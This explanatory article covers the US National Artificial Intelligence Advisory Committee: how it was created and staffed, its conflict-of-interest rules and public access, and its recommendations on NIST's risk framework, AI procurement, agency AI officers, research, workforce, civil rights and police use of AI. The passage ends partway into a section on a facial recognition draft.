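# The US National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee: its reports, recommendations and influence

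## How the committee was created, who sat on it and how it worked

The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC) is a panel of outside experts that advises the President on artificial intelligence (AI). Congress ordered its creation in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, and the Department of Commerce appointed the first 27 members in April 2022. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce agency, administers the committee, which does not make rules or award funding. The committee issued its first report, the Year One Report, in May 2023, 19 papers of recommendations between August 2023 and September 2024, and a set of proposals for the second Trump administration in January 2025. It still exists, though NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)* page, updated in July 2026, lists no scheduled meetings.

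In NIST's announcement of the appointments, *U.S. Department of Commerce Appoints 27 Members to National AI Advisory Committee*, Deputy Secretary of Commerce Don Graves called the coming recommendations "building blocks for U.S. AI policy for decades to come". That was a lot to expect of a part-time, unpaid body, and the section of law that created it does not require a President to act on its advice.

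### The statute and the charter

The Act became law as part of the annual defense authorization act, which Congress passed over President Trump's veto on 1 January 2021. Section 5104, now in the U.S. Code, makes the Secretary of Commerce responsible for choosing the members of the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee. The Secretary sets up the committee in consultation with the White House science office, the Departments of Defense, Energy, State and Justice, and the Director of National Intelligence. The committee advises the President and the National AI Initiative Office, which coordinates federal AI work from the White House.

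Congress listed thirteen subjects for that advice. About half concern the National AI Initiative, the federal program of research and coordination that the same Act created, including whether it meets its goals, how it divides its funding and whether it needs updating. The rest include American competitiveness, displaced workers, legal liability, rural and tribal communities, and progress toward artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most kinds of thinking. Congress did not rank the subjects, so the members were nearly free to choose among them, and their choices are better evidence of their own priorities than of their mandate.

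The law also required the committee to submit its first report to the President and ten congressional committees within a year of 1 January 2021, and another at least every three years after that. The Commerce Department appointed the first members in April 2022, after the first deadline had passed.

Section 5104 also required the chair to establish a subcommittee on AI in law enforcement. Under the statute, this Law Enforcement Subcommittee advises the President on bias (including government use of facial recognition), data security, ways to adopt AI while limiting abuse, and legal standards for privacy, civil rights and disability rights. NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Charter*, signed in September 2021, added a requirement that the full committee deliberate on the subcommittee's advice and adopt it before it is sent on.

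The U.S. Code makes the Initiative Office responsible for the committee's technical and administrative support, but Commerce delegated the administration to NIST. Under the charter, a NIST employee serves as the Designated Federal Officer, who calls or approves every meeting, prepares the agenda, attends throughout and can adjourn in the public interest. The members cannot meet without the officer's approval, so the government can limit how active the committee is.

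In 2021, NIST estimated that the committee would cost $300,000 a year and need one and a half staff positions. The renewed charter of September 2024, NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Charter* (2024), raised the estimate to $750,000 and two positions. It kept the minimum of nine members, capped membership at 35, and allowed one- and two-year terms alongside the usual three-year terms so that members would not all leave together.

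The committee and its charter fall under the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) of 1972, which governs how outside groups advise the US government. Agencies must announce such committees' meetings in the Federal Register, open them to the public and make the papers available. Congress exempted this committee from section 14 of the act, which would otherwise have ended it after two years without renewal. The committee is therefore permanent, although its charter needs periodic renewal.

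### The members

NIST (2021) called for nominations to the committee and its subcommittee in September 2021, with a deadline of 25 October. By then 487 had arrived, according to NAIAC's *Year 1 Report* (2023). Officials vetted the selected nominees for security and conflicts of interest, and each certified that he or she was not a registered lobbyist or foreign agent. The 27 who came through received three-year terms and met for the first time on 4 May 2022. One left within months: Zoë Baird of the Markle Foundation, who chaired the working group on international cooperation, resigned in October 2022 to take a post in the Commerce Department. The biographies of the remaining 26 in the Year One Report give this distribution by main employer:

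| Employer | Number | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 12 | James Manyika (Google), Sayan Chakraborty (Workday), Jack Clark (Anthropic), Paula Goldman (Salesforce), Ashley Llorens (Microsoft), Haniyeh Mahmoudian (DataRobot), Christina Montgomery (IBM), Liz O'Sullivan (Vera), Navrina Singh (Credo AI), Swami Sivasubramanian (Amazon Web Services), Keith Strier (NVIDIA), Reggie Townsend (SAS Institute) |
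| Universities | 7 | David Danks (UC San Diego), Daniel Ho (Stanford), Ayanna Howard (Ohio State), Jon Kleinberg (Cornell), Ramayya Krishnan (Carnegie Mellon), Fred Oswald (Rice), Frank Pasquale (Brooklyn Law School) |
| Nonprofits | 5 | Miriam Vogel (EqualAI), Yll Bajraktari (Special Competitive Studies Project), Susan Gonzales (AIandYou), Janet Haven (Data & Society), Trooper Sanders (Benefits Data Trust) |
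| Trade association | 1 | Victoria Espinel (BSA, The Software Alliance) |
| Labor federation | 1 | Amanda Ballantyne (AFL-CIO Technology Institute) |

Nobody on the list worked for a federal laboratory or a disability rights organization, although Congress had said the committee should draw expertise from both.

The Secretary of Commerce chooses the committee's chair and vice chair. The first charter set their tenure at two years, which the Secretary could change, and Miriam Vogel and James Manyika held the posts for three. Vogel, the chair, ran EqualAI, a nonprofit that works to reduce unconscious bias in AI, and had earlier served as an associate deputy attorney general and as a White House official in two administrations. Vogel created the Law Enforcement Subcommittee at the first meeting, according to ExecutiveGov (2022), but Commerce did not appoint its members until April 2023. Manyika,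 the vice chair, was a senior vice president at Google and led Google Research, after years directing research on technology and the economy at the McKinsey Global Institute. Both sat ex officio on every working group and signed the letter to the President that opens the Year One Report.

Membership changed little before 2025. NAIAC's *Year-Two Insights Report* (2024), dated May, lists 23 members, all from the original group. Chakraborty had left in January 2024 and Pasquale in February. Bajraktari had also left, but the committee's web page, saved in January 2025 as NAIAC's *National AI Advisory Committee*, does not give the date. In September 2024 the U.S. Department of Commerce added four people: Aneesh Chopra of the company Arcadia, a former US chief technology officer; Beth Cobert, a former acting head of the federal personnel office; Angie Cooper of Heartland Forward; and Christopher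 Howard of Arizona State University. That brought membership back to 27, as listed in NAIAC's *Findings and Recommendation* (2024), a paper on testing police AI tools from the same month. Some members had changed jobs by then, including Strier, who had moved from NVIDIA to its rival AMD.

The terms of the 23 original members ended in April 2025, while those of the four members who joined later run to September 2027. Without reappointments or new members, the committee would have fallen below the charter's minimum of nine. NIST now provides the list of members only on request.

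### From draft to recommendation

Small groups did most of the drafting. MeriTalk reported that Vogel announced five groups at the first meeting and that every member would serve on two. They covered trustworthy AI, research and development, the workforce, international cooperation, and "U.S. leadership and competitiveness", which in practice meant how the government organized its own AI activity. The groups spent their first months hearing from agencies and outside experts, then drafted text for the whole committee. The committee issued the Year One Report as the consensus of all its members, but noted that it might not reflect each member's complete opinion.

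After that report the committee reorganized its groups. It combined research and competitiveness in a group on "AI futures", created a separate group on AI literacy, and replaced the trustworthy AI group with one on safety, trust and rights. The workforce and international groups continued. By April 2024 most members served on one group instead of two. The committee also began issuing short papers on single subjects instead of saving its advice for a yearly volume.

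The paper on testing police AI tools shows how a text moved through the committee. The Law Enforcement Subcommittee drafted it, as a working group did for other papers. The draft was up for deliberation at the public meeting of 2 May 2024, after a presentation to members on ethics rules and conflicts of interest (NAIAC agenda, 2024). The committee passed the recommendations, with edits, on 22 July. It left the findings, the explanatory part of the document, for a separate vote, which was on NAIAC's agenda for 4 September 2024. The finished paper came out that month.

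The charter requires a quorum for a vote of half or just over half of the members who have no conflict of interest in the matter. Voting followed a fixed procedure, recorded in NAIAC's minutes of 22 February 2024. Vogel moved the vote, staff polled each member by name, and a majority decided. Members could also approve a text subject to edits, as Vogel did that day.

The committee's web page separates its 19 papers of recommendations from 12 "non-decisional documents", which include findings, statements, the proceedings of an expert panel, a guide to the reasons for regulating AI and answers to common questions about generative AI. Broadly, the non-decisional documents provide information, while the recommendations are proposals for government action. Members could still vote on a non-decisional document, as they did in February 2024 when they approved the subcommittee's roadmap for its first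 year. The Year One Report is also listed as non-decisional, so a count of only the papers listed as recommendations would miss its 24 recommended actions, the committee's largest set.

### Industry's seats and the conflict rules

In 2023, twelve of the 26 members worked for companies, and Espinel, who came from a trade association, brought industry's share to half. Axios' *Biden administration takes step forward on AI policy* (2022) highlighted the new panel's executives from Google, Workday, Salesforce, NVIDIA, Microsoft and Amazon. The clearest complaint about the committee's composition came from Sylvia Trujillo of OCHIN, a nonprofit health technology network. In NAIAC's *Public Questions and Comments Received During Online Registration* (2022), she objected that no member represented clinicians who treat underserved communities and urged the committee to form a health care working group,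 which it did not do. No one else in that collection of 42 questions and comments objected to industry's share. Four members later wrote in the Year One Report that American policy should put civil and human rights ahead of corporate concerns, but they were criticizing the direction of the advice, not the allocation of seats.

The terms of appointment address concerns about industry influence. Commerce chose members in their individual capacity, not as delegates of their employers, and asked each to serve as a special government employee, subject to federal ethics law. Under the 2024 charter, these members must file a financial disclosure every year and complete ethics training. They must not discuss or vote on a matter in which they, their spouse or their employer has a financial interest, unless an exception or waiver applies. The industry members in 2023 were also too few to form a majority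 on their own at a full meeting.

These rules work best against narrow conflicts, such as a stake in a particular contract. They are less effective on broad policy, which was most of what the committee discussed. Federal ethics regulations let advisory committee members take part in matters of general application when the conflict arises from their outside job and the matter affects their employer only as one of a class. For example, the committee endorsed a national pool of computing power for researchers, which would bring business to chip makers and cloud providers as a group. Wider use of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to handling the risks of AI systems, could raise demand for the tools that firms such as Credo AI and Vera sell. Members from those firms could probably have voted on both matters.

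The disclosure forms are confidential, so outsiders cannot check who should have stepped aside. The rules also do not cover a member's general outlook or the help that an employer provides. In the Year-Two report, the members thanked the staff at their own organizations for supporting the committee's work, and a large company can spare more staff than a small nonprofit. The balance of seats therefore mattered, though none of this is evidence that anyone voted for an employer's benefit. Congress had asked for a breadth of backgrounds but had not specified what share of seats each should have.

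### Public access

The committee counted three public meetings in its first year: the opening session in May 2022, one at Stanford University that October and one at the software company SAS in February 2023. A fourth, on 25 April 2023, considered the final draft of the Year One Report. By March 2023 the committee had received 51 comments, but 42 of them were entries that people had typed when registering online for the first meeting, many only a sentence long. The other nine were separate submissions, including three from the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a nonprofit in Washington that became the committee's most persistent critic on public access.

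On its web page about the committee, CAIDP complained that members had answered none of more than 20 questions from the public at an open meeting, and that by mid-October 2022 NIST had posted neither the comments nor the meeting records that FACA requires. It also objected to NIST's plan, announced in July 2022, to hire the Institute for Defense Analyses without competition to do research and draft the committee's reports for the members' approval. CAIDP asked why a contractor should write what Congress wanted from the members. The committee credited the content of the Year One Report to its working groups, though a contractor could still have drafted some of it.

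In a letter of 3 March 2023, CAIDP (2023) asked for a chance to comment on the draft report. It compared the committee with the task force planning the National AI Research Resource, a proposed pool of computing power, which had published an interim report, taken comments on it for five weeks and held a listening session. The comparison was fair but weaker as a legal argument, because FACA gives the public a right to submit statements to a committee but does not require a comment period on drafts.

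CAIDP got some of what it wanted. The comments from the October meeting went online after it complained, and the missing subcommittee had members by the spring. In its second year the committee met in public nearly every month. Over three days in June 2023 it heard from civil rights groups, trade unions and associations of under-represented technologists, and later sessions included AI researchers, copyright organizations and safety specialists. The web page lists 22 meetings up to September 2024, and NAIAC's *Meeting Agenda* (2024) adds another in San Diego that October. Submitting written comments remained simple. For the meeting of 1 August 2024, NIST accepted emails until the afternoon before and treated them all as public documents, according to its *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee* (2024). That July the committee also held a 90-minute online listening session, in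 which six of its 23 members took part, according to NAIAC's *Listening Session Minutes* (2024).

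## What the members agreed on: stronger federal AI offices, more research and a trained workforce

The committee's members differed on how strictly the law should control AI, but they agreed that the federal government should start by building up its own ability to use and oversee AI, and by encouraging everyone else to manage the risks with a voluntary framework that NIST had already written. In the Year One Report, NAIAC turned this position into 24 recommended actions under four themes: ten on leadership in trustworthy AI, three on research and development, six on the workforce and five on international cooperation.

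The case for starting there was strong. Many agencies had not carried out the AI duties that Congress and two presidents had already given them, and they probably would not have carried out new rules either without people to apply them. Existing laws against discrimination in hiring, housing and lending already covered AI tools, but the agencies that enforce those laws had few staff who could investigate an algorithm. NIST's framework was ready to use and had support from companies, civil rights organizations and members of Congress. A President could also begin much of the work by executive order, while a new law might take years.

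### A voluntary framework and ways to spread it

NIST published the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) in January 2023, as Congress had directed. It covers every stage of an AI system's life, from design to daily use. It describes a trustworthy system as reliable, safe, secure, accountable, explainable, fair and protective of privacy. NIST designed it for any industry or country. Users can adapt it to a particular setting, such as hiring or housing, by writing a "profile".

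NAIAC asked the President to order at least three agencies to try the framework and report within a year on the difficulties, the benefits and the prospects for wider use. The Initiative Office or the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies' spending and management for the President, could then lead a review of the results. A trial on this scale might have exposed problems before every agency had to face them, though the committee did not suggest how the reviewers should judge success.

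To reach companies, the committee proposed training, especially for small businesses. It also proposed stronger measures. The government could require recipients of federal funding to use the AI RMF, and OMB could guide agencies to check that their contractors had adopted it "or a similar framework". Under another proposal, a task force of four agencies would set up a jointly funded public-private body to help small and medium-sized organizations, which rarely have their own specialists. The body would publish its methods and training materials under open licenses, and most of its projects would have to address needs identified by affected communities.

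A voluntary framework can give engineers, managers and regulators a common vocabulary, and can offer a starting point to organizations that want to act responsibly but do not know how, but it cannot compel unwilling organizations to act. Nextgov's *President's AI advisory committee says the government needs clearer leadership* (2023) noted that neither the AI RMF nor the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a 2022 statement of principles, was enforceable. The AI RMF also gives injured people no right to compensation and does not set one acceptable level of risk. A profile reflects the user's own risk tolerance, so two companies could both follow the framework and accept very different dangers.

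Conditions on contracts and grants, the most forceful part of the proposal, would have overcome part of this weakness by binding any organization that wanted federal money. However, the phrase "or a similar framework" would have let a company substitute a weaker policy of its own unless officials examined it, and the conditions would not have applied to companies that neither sold to the government nor took its grants. Four members also wanted Congress to legislate.

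### Buying AI

NAIAC returned to federal purchasing in *AI's Procurement Challenge* (October 2023). The government had spent an estimated $3.3 billion on AI contracts in 2022, about two and a half times as much as in 2017, and more than half of the AI it used came from commercial vendors. Its contracting rules, the Federal Acquisition Regulation, dated from 1984. Many contracting officers knew little about AI and could not easily specify what they needed or spot a misleading claim.

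The paper lists many techniques for dealing with this. With a statement of objectives, an agency describes the result it wants, such as less bias, and each bidder proposes the tasks and standards for achieving it. A surveillance plan then sets out how the agency will monitor the contractor's performance. Agencies can also test a product on the actual task before relying on it, since a system that works well in one setting may fail in another. The committee offered all of these as options. It firmly asked only that each agency make AI procurement a priority and include it in its plan for the next presidential transition.

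Seven months later the members had concluded that good techniques were not enough. NAIAC's *Provide Authority and Resources to Promote Responsible Procurement Innovation for AI* (2024) reported that the acquisition rules were more flexible than most contracting teams believed. Officials stuck to familiar methods because they feared legal challenges from losing bidders, public criticism and damage to their careers. The committee therefore called for wider buying powers and "procurement innovation labs" where staff could try new methods and record what worked.

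The committee's model was the Department of Defense, which accounted for 87% of the value of federal AI contracts in one analysis. The department can use "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside the acquisition regulation. Its Tradewind program typically awarded agreements for prototypes within 30 to 60 days, and officials could test a product before committing to a final contract. The committee acknowledged that such agreements may escape rules that protect taxpayers, that they require less transparency, and that they are hard to manage because each one is different. It expected the labs to restore some oversight by documenting the process. This is plausible, though a lab inside the purchasing agency is a weaker check than a rule that outsiders can enforce.

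The evidence the members cited also suggested that training mattered more than new powers. William Roberts, a former federal acquisition official, had told the Senate he feared that very few offices would use additional authority without better-trained staff. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, has since studied several agencies' purchases of AI. It found that some had used agreements outside the acquisition regulation to develop more advanced systems, and that agencies still faced strategic and program-level problems in buying AI.

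### Who should be in charge

Much of the Year One Report concerns offices and the posts within them. The Initiative Office had been without a director since August 2022 and, for most of its existence, had relied on three full-time employees on loan from other agencies. The post of US chief technology officer had been empty throughout the Biden administration. NAIAC wanted the President to fill both posts immediately and give the Initiative Office at least six permanent staff.

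The committee also proposed two additions to the White House. A Chief Responsible AI Officer would coordinate agencies' work and push them to apply the principles of trustworthy AI. An Emerging Technology Council, perhaps chaired by the Vice President, would bring together 19 senior officials, including ten cabinet secretaries, and give equal weight to civil rights, the economy and national security. The committee's reason was that several White House offices each handled part of technology policy, leaving gaps and duplicating work.

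The members described their proposals as alternative ways of organizing leadership. They suggested that the new officer could sit in either OMB or the Initiative Office, and that the council could be temporary or permanent. This was tactful, since a President's staff know their own working relationships better than outside advisers do, but the committee never chose between strengthening the office that Congress had created and building a more powerful body above it.

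The committee was firmer about the agencies, proposing that each have a senior official with the authority and staff to decide whether an AI tool was suitable, oversee its use, run pilot projects and make sure the agency met its legal duties. An agency could give the job to its existing chief technology or information officer, or appoint a Chief AI Officer. The committee wanted the requirement to cover at least the cabinet departments and the other large agencies subject to the Chief Financial Officers Act. It suggested an executive order to create the requirement, followed by an OMB memorandum on how to choose and empower the officials. In 2018, Congress had similarly required every agency to name a chief data officer.

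The evidence for this recommendation was that agencies had not met their existing obligations on AI. A 2019 executive order required agencies with regulatory powers to publish plans for regulating AI, but 36 of 40 cabinet-level departments and independent regulators had not done so. A second order, from 2020, required agencies to publish an AI use case inventory, a list of the ways they use AI. Of the 23 large agencies known to have made significant use of AI in 2020, 13 had not published one. OMB was also late with guidance on buying and using AI, which Congress had expected in final form by March 2022.

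The figures on plans and inventories came from a Stanford University paper by Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho. Ho sat on the committee, which also thanked Lawrence and Cui for supporting its report. These ties are little reason to doubt the counts, because anyone could look for the missing documents. The cause of the failures is less certain. The committee pointed out that agencies could hand these duties to junior staff without the power to make decisions. A shortage of money or expertise would produce the same result, and some of the 40 agencies may have had little AI to regulate. A senior official would help most with the lack of decision-making power and least with a shortage of money, which is presumably why the committee asked for both authority and resources.

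### Research and measurement

The largest research proposal the committee endorsed came from the task force planning the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a proposed pool of computing for researchers. The task force had published its final plan in January 2023, after finding that students, nonprofits, local and tribal agencies, startups and small businesses increasingly could not afford to take part in AI research. NAIAC asked the White House to work with Congress to carry out the plan. It also warned against concentrating more power in industry and favored drawing resources from many providers in rotation. Members from Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business agreed, although a resource that depended on a few large suppliers might have suited their employers better.

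The second proposal was for "broad, substantial investments" in sociotechnical research, the study of a technology together with the people and institutions around it. While a technical test of an AI hiring tool might measure its accuracy, sociotechnical researchers might interview applicants, watch how recruiters use the scores and ask whether the employer needs the tool at all. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's academic science, would pay for new methods. NIST would turn them into repeatable tests and standards, and the Initiative Office would support research linking the findings to policy. The committee could not say how much the government already spent on such work, because no system existed to identify it.

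That gap was one argument for the third proposal, an AI Research and Innovation Observatory. It would collect consistent data on federal AI funding, programs and use, follow progress in industry and abroad, and look for neglected areas of research. It would report to officials and the public at least once every three years. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, explained the reasoning in a personal statement in the Year One Report: "You can’t manage what you can’t measure." Clark described how developers notice a strange trait in a model, devise a metric for it and use that metric to test every later version. Clark argued that officials could design better policies if they could measure the wider AI world in the same way.

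The argument is persuasive but incomplete. Officials cannot supervise an agency's use of AI without knowing where the agency uses it. But measuring a harmful trait does not determine what to do about it or who should bear the burden of removing it. The observatory would also have depended on federal agencies to label and report their AI programs, and many of them had ignored an order to list the systems they used. The committee's members knew that a three-year reporting cycle was slow for a field that had changed greatly in the committee's first year, and they hoped for more frequent reports. Stanford's AI Index, which the committee cited, already gathered much of the public data, but the government could add authority and access to its own records.

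The committee addressed the use of AI in research a year later, in two papers dated May 2024. NIST's catalog of the committee's work, *Archived Information* (2025), lists *Harnessing AI for Scientific Progress* among the formal recommendations, but *Enhancing AI's Positive Impact on Science and Medicine* only as non-decisional findings.

### Workers, civil servants and the public

The committee's recommendations on jobs began with the Department of Labor's surveys, which gave a good national picture of employment but could not quickly show which skills a particular town was gaining or losing. NAIAC recommended that the department modernize this system so that it provides timely local data, help states improve their technology, and study the position of gig workers. The department would have to protect personal information as strictly as the Census Bureau does. Better data could help workers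 choose training courses and employers find staff, but it would not create jobs or pay for the training.

The committee's more ambitious ideas addressed the government's own shortage of skills. One federal agency had told GAO in 2021 that it had more than 2,000 vacancies requiring digital skills. The committee endorsed a United States Digital Service Academy, a university modeled on the military academies. Its first class would have 500 students, who would work in government for five years in return for their education. The idea came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an earlier federal panel whose executive director, Yll Bajraktari, was now a member of the committee. The members added public administration and the social study of technology to the commission's largely technical curriculum.

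An academy would take years to produce graduates, so the committee also suggested faster routes. Existing colleges could offer similar degrees in return for public service. The Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, could create career tracks in AI, and current employees could receive training. A reserve corps would let outside experts work for agencies for up to 38 days a year.

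The members also wanted to lower immigration barriers. More than half of the country's AI workforce was born abroad, as were about two-thirds of its AI graduates. The main visa for skilled workers had an annual limit of 65,000, plus 20,000 for people with graduate degrees, and raising these numbers would require an act of Congress. The committee did not propose a new limit or specify which rules should change.

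After the Year One Report, the committee's workforce advice shifted from federal employees to the general public. NAIAC's *Enhancing AI Literacy for the United States of America* (2023) called for a national campaign to teach people what AI is, where they meet it and what its benefits and risks are. It cited a Pew Research Center survey in which 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in August 2023, up from 38% the previous December. The campaign would give priority to students, underrepresented communities and the workers most likely to lose jobs to AI. It would also need to work offline, because about a fifth of households had no internet access at home.

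The committee's plans for AI literacy depended on many different bodies cooperating. It asked companies to pay for teaching that did not promote their products, and federal agencies to open existing grants to AI literacy. It wanted professional associations for doctors, lawyers and social workers to include the subject in licensing and continuing education, and unions to demand training in contract negotiations. A President can direct the agencies but can only encourage companies, associations and unions. Contributions to the proposed AI Literacy Fund would also have been voluntary for AI companies, although telecommunications companies must pay into the Universal Service Fund, which the committee took as its model. As an alternative, the committee suggested asking Congress to raise the money.

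NAIAC's *National Campaign on Lifelong AI Career Success* (2023), from the same month, concerned people who start or restart careers later in life, especially veterans, military spouses and caregivers. The committee asked the administration to challenge prejudice against older workers, advise them on moving into AI-related jobs and obtain "measurable commitments" from employers on hiring, training and mentoring. It did not say what employers should measure or which department should lead. A month earlier it had recommended a "Second Chance Skills and Opportunity Moonshot". In American policy, "second chance" programs usually help people with criminal records. These papers widened the group the committee hoped to reach, but they relied more on publicity and goodwill than its civil service plans did.

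### Cooperation abroad

NAIAC hoped to make the AI RMF a common reference for other governments. It asked the administration to fund translations, workshops at international institutions and technical help for foreign officials, which NIST would organize with the State Department. NIST had done something similar with its earlier cybersecurity framework. If other countries based their rules on the same ideas about risk, American companies would find it easier to comply with them, which would benefit trade. But shared terms would not remove the difference between the AI RMF, which is voluntary, and the binding rules the European Union was already preparing in its AI Act.

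Two further proposals would have created new institutions. The first was a coalition of countries to apply AI to climate problems, which the State Department would establish with the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. Current climate models work well for the whole planet but poorly for a single locality, and the members thought detailed AI simulations could help governments prepare for floods or extreme weather. They acknowledged that such systems consume large amounts of electricity and water. They did not name any partner countries or a first project in the recommendation.

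The committee's plan for a Multilateral AI Research Institute was more developed. NSF would lead the institute with the State Department, open a center in the United States and connect it to laboratories and universities abroad. The committee listed nine founding partners, including Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, and wanted the institute to work with the European Union and find a way to include emerging economies. NSF could begin without new legal authority.

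The Year One Report said little about poorer countries, mainly suggesting that an accord or summits might bring closer cooperation with the Global South and the Asia-Pacific region. In August 2023, the committee made these countries the subject of its first separate recommendation paper, *International Emerging Economies*.

### Sums and deadlines

Most of the 24 actions in the Year One Report named an agency or office to carry them out, but few gave a dollar amount or a date. Only the trial of the AI RMF had a deadline for results, set at one year after a President signed the order. The committee asked for "adequate" funding for NIST's AI work and "robust support" for labor statistics, after noting that the statistics bureau had sought $673.4 million for 2023. An administration could claim to have followed such advice after almost any budget increase.

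Only two actions specified how much new money the committee wanted. NAIAC asked Congress for at least $60 million over five years for the research institute. It also wanted at least $4.45 million more for the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division to investigate discrimination by algorithms. The division listed one attorney for its AI program and had requested 15 more. The committee took this figure, its most precise request, from the department's own budget proposal for 2023. Nextgov noted that Congress had already funded 16 attorney positions for that year by the time the committee was finishing its report.

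## Where priorities differed: civil rights, policing and the risks of advanced AI

Four members, Janet Haven, Liz O'Sullivan, Amanda Ballantyne and Frank Pasquale, had urged the committee to base its work on a set of rights, like those in the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. In a joint statement that NAIAC printed with the Year One Report, they welcomed many of the recommendations but objected that the challenges of AI were "not only immediate and tactical" and that the report's references to the Blueprint were insufficient.

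The Blueprint's five principles call for AI systems that are safe and effective, do not discriminate and protect people's data. People should also know when an automated system is in use and be able to turn to a human instead. NAIAC listed nearly the same ideas as "core beliefs" in its introduction. But it did not turn them into a test that AI systems had to pass, and only one of its 24 actions, on resources for civil rights enforcement, was mainly about rights.

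The four members wanted American policy to put civil and human rights ahead of corporate concerns and Congress to pass laws, starting with data privacy. They also proposed audits with public participation, ways for people who are harmed to get redress, and protection for low-paid workers whose employers use algorithms to hire, monitor and fire them. Two months earlier, CAIDP had asked the committee to support new laws and carry out the Blueprint.

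Other members focused on risk. In a separate statement, Christina Montgomery wrote that IBM had advocated risk-based regulation, which would balance AI's potential against its near-term and long-term dangers. Victoria Espinel, who had chaired the group on trustworthy AI, emphasized public trust. She wanted the government to use the AI RMF and encourage companies to adopt it. Neither opposed civil rights or new laws, and Montgomery thought companies should sometimes ask whether to build a system at all.

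Risk-based and rights-based approaches would often lead to the same safeguards. A risk-based reviewer of a hiring tool, for example, would estimate how often it treats applicants unfairly, how much harm that does and whether safeguards could reduce the risk to an acceptable level. A rights-based reviewer would first ask what every applicant is owed, such as equal treatment and an explanation. The two reviewers would be most likely to disagree about a tool that helps many people but wrongs a few, and about who may decide that the risk is acceptable.

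### Setting a limit on risk

After the Year One Report, the committee made "rights-respecting AI" one of nine focus areas, according to NIST, and the four members formed a working group on it. *Implementing the NIST AI RMF With a Rights-Respecting Approach* (Haven, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2023) argued that the government's duty to protect civil rights limits how much risk a federal agency can accept when it uses the AI RMF, the framework that other committee members favored. The framework leaves risk tolerance to its users, so an agency that adopts it must set its own.

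The full committee accepted this argument in *Implementing the NIST AI RMF with a Rights-Respecting Approach* (2023). It recommended that agencies responsible for areas such as housing, employment and voting prioritize civil rights when setting their risk tolerance. If even the best available technology remained too risky, an agency could decide not to use AI. The committee also recommended that each agency define algorithmic discrimination in its own field, with examples, and that regulators have the technical staff to investigate it, perhaps in a specialized office.

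For federal agencies, this addressed much of the four members' objection. But the committee did not say how an agency should decide when a risk to civil rights was too great. It did not mention the Blueprint or ask for new legislation, and for private companies it proposed enforcing existing civil rights law. It also told agencies to build on a definition of algorithmic discrimination from one of President Biden's executive orders, and a later President could revoke that order.

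### Police use of AI

The Year One Report did not cover policing. Vogel and Manyika acknowledged this gap in their opening letter, and the four members wanted the committee to correct it. In August 2023 the Law Enforcement Subcommittee began work on the four subjects Congress had assigned to it, including bias and legal standards.

Its ten members had very different interests in the outcome. Armando Aguilar was an assistant police chief in Miami. Anthony Bak worked for Palantir, a data analysis company, and Benji Hutchinson for Rank One Computing, which sells facial recognition. Esha Bhandari was a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). Jane Bambauer, Jennifer Eberhardt, Farhang Heydari, Rashawn Ray and Cynthia Rudin were researchers. Ballantyne was the only member who also sat on the full committee.

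The recommendations from the subcommittee's work would have let police agencies use AI, without banning any type of tool, if the public could find out which tools the agencies had, what rules officers followed, how often they used the tools and whether the tools worked.

As a first step, the committee recommended in February 2024 that two exceptions to the AI use case inventory be narrowed, according to NIST's catalog of its papers. One exception covered "common commercial products". The 2020 executive order behind the inventory gave word processors and map navigation as examples, but police agencies buy many powerful tools ready-made and could try to claim the same exception for them. The other covered "sensitive law enforcement" information. Secrecy is much easier to justify for details that would help a suspect escape than for the fact that an agency owns a facial recognition system.

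The committee then proposed two disclosures for high-risk AI, which includes facial recognition. A public use policy would set out what officers may and may not do with a tool, who may use it and how long the agency keeps the data. A yearly summary report would describe how the agency had used it. Outsiders could compare the two, but the comparison would be only as accurate as the agency's records.

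### Testing a tool in the field

A police department that buys an AI tool often has to rely on the seller's tests, which may take place in much easier conditions than police face. OMB had already told federal agencies to test AI in real-world settings, but few resources explained how. NAIAC's *Field Testing of Law Enforcement AI Tools* (2024) provided a checklist for such tests. The committee also recommended that OMB promote a standard approach, that agencies publish their plans and results even if they reject the tool, and that the Justice Department fund tests by state and local police. A federal agency could skip its own test if another agency had tested the tool for the same use in similar conditions.

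Suppose a city police department wants to try software that searches street-camera video for a car described by a robbery witness. The department first describes the software and classifies its use as AI-assisted surveillance. It then writes down that only trained detectives may use the software, and only in robbery cases, and specifies whether a match can help justify a search. It attaches its assessment of the tool's likely impact and identifies the baseline as detectives watching the video themselves.

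Under the checklist, the department next chooses the strongest test it can manage from six ranked methods, which range from a comparison of similar cases, the weakest, to a blind randomized trial, the strongest. In an ordinary randomized trial, the department would randomly assign each new robbery to detectives with or without the software. In a blind trial, the detectives would also not know whether a lead came from the software. If the department thought it wrong to withhold a useful tool from some victims, it could introduce the software in one precinct after another and compare the precincts.

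The researchers also decide in advance what to measure. For each case, they might record whether the software found the right car, flagged a wrong one or missed it, and how many hours the detectives spent. Across the department, they could track false arrests, complaints, public trust and the share of robberies solved. They would compare error rates between racial groups, which requires deciding whether to record the driver's race or the owner's. The committee warned that a difference between groups does not prove discrimination, because it may have another cause.

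The last steps are to decide how long to run the test and when to repeat it. If detectives solved 30 of 100 robberies with the software and 25 of 100 without it, the difference could easily be due to chance, and the department would need more cases. The department might also plan to retest the software after a major update.

The committee gave the example of a Miami police center that supplies detectives with video and other information. Researchers had found that cases with the center's help had 66% higher odds of being solved than similar cases without it. If detectives would have solved 40% of cases without the center, they would solve about 53% with it. The researchers did not assign the cases at random, so some of the gap may come from other differences between the cases.

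The checklist would give a city council much better evidence than a sales presentation. But it has no pass mark, and it leaves the department to decide what to do with the results.

### The facial recognition draft

The subcommittee could not agree on facial recognition. NAIAC's *Discussing a Framework for the Responsible Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), a draft that the subcommittee prepared for the full committee in July, starts from the view that the technology can improve police work, that unconstrained use seriously threatens civil liberties and that current law does not control it adequately. Where members disagreed, the draft sets out alternatives:

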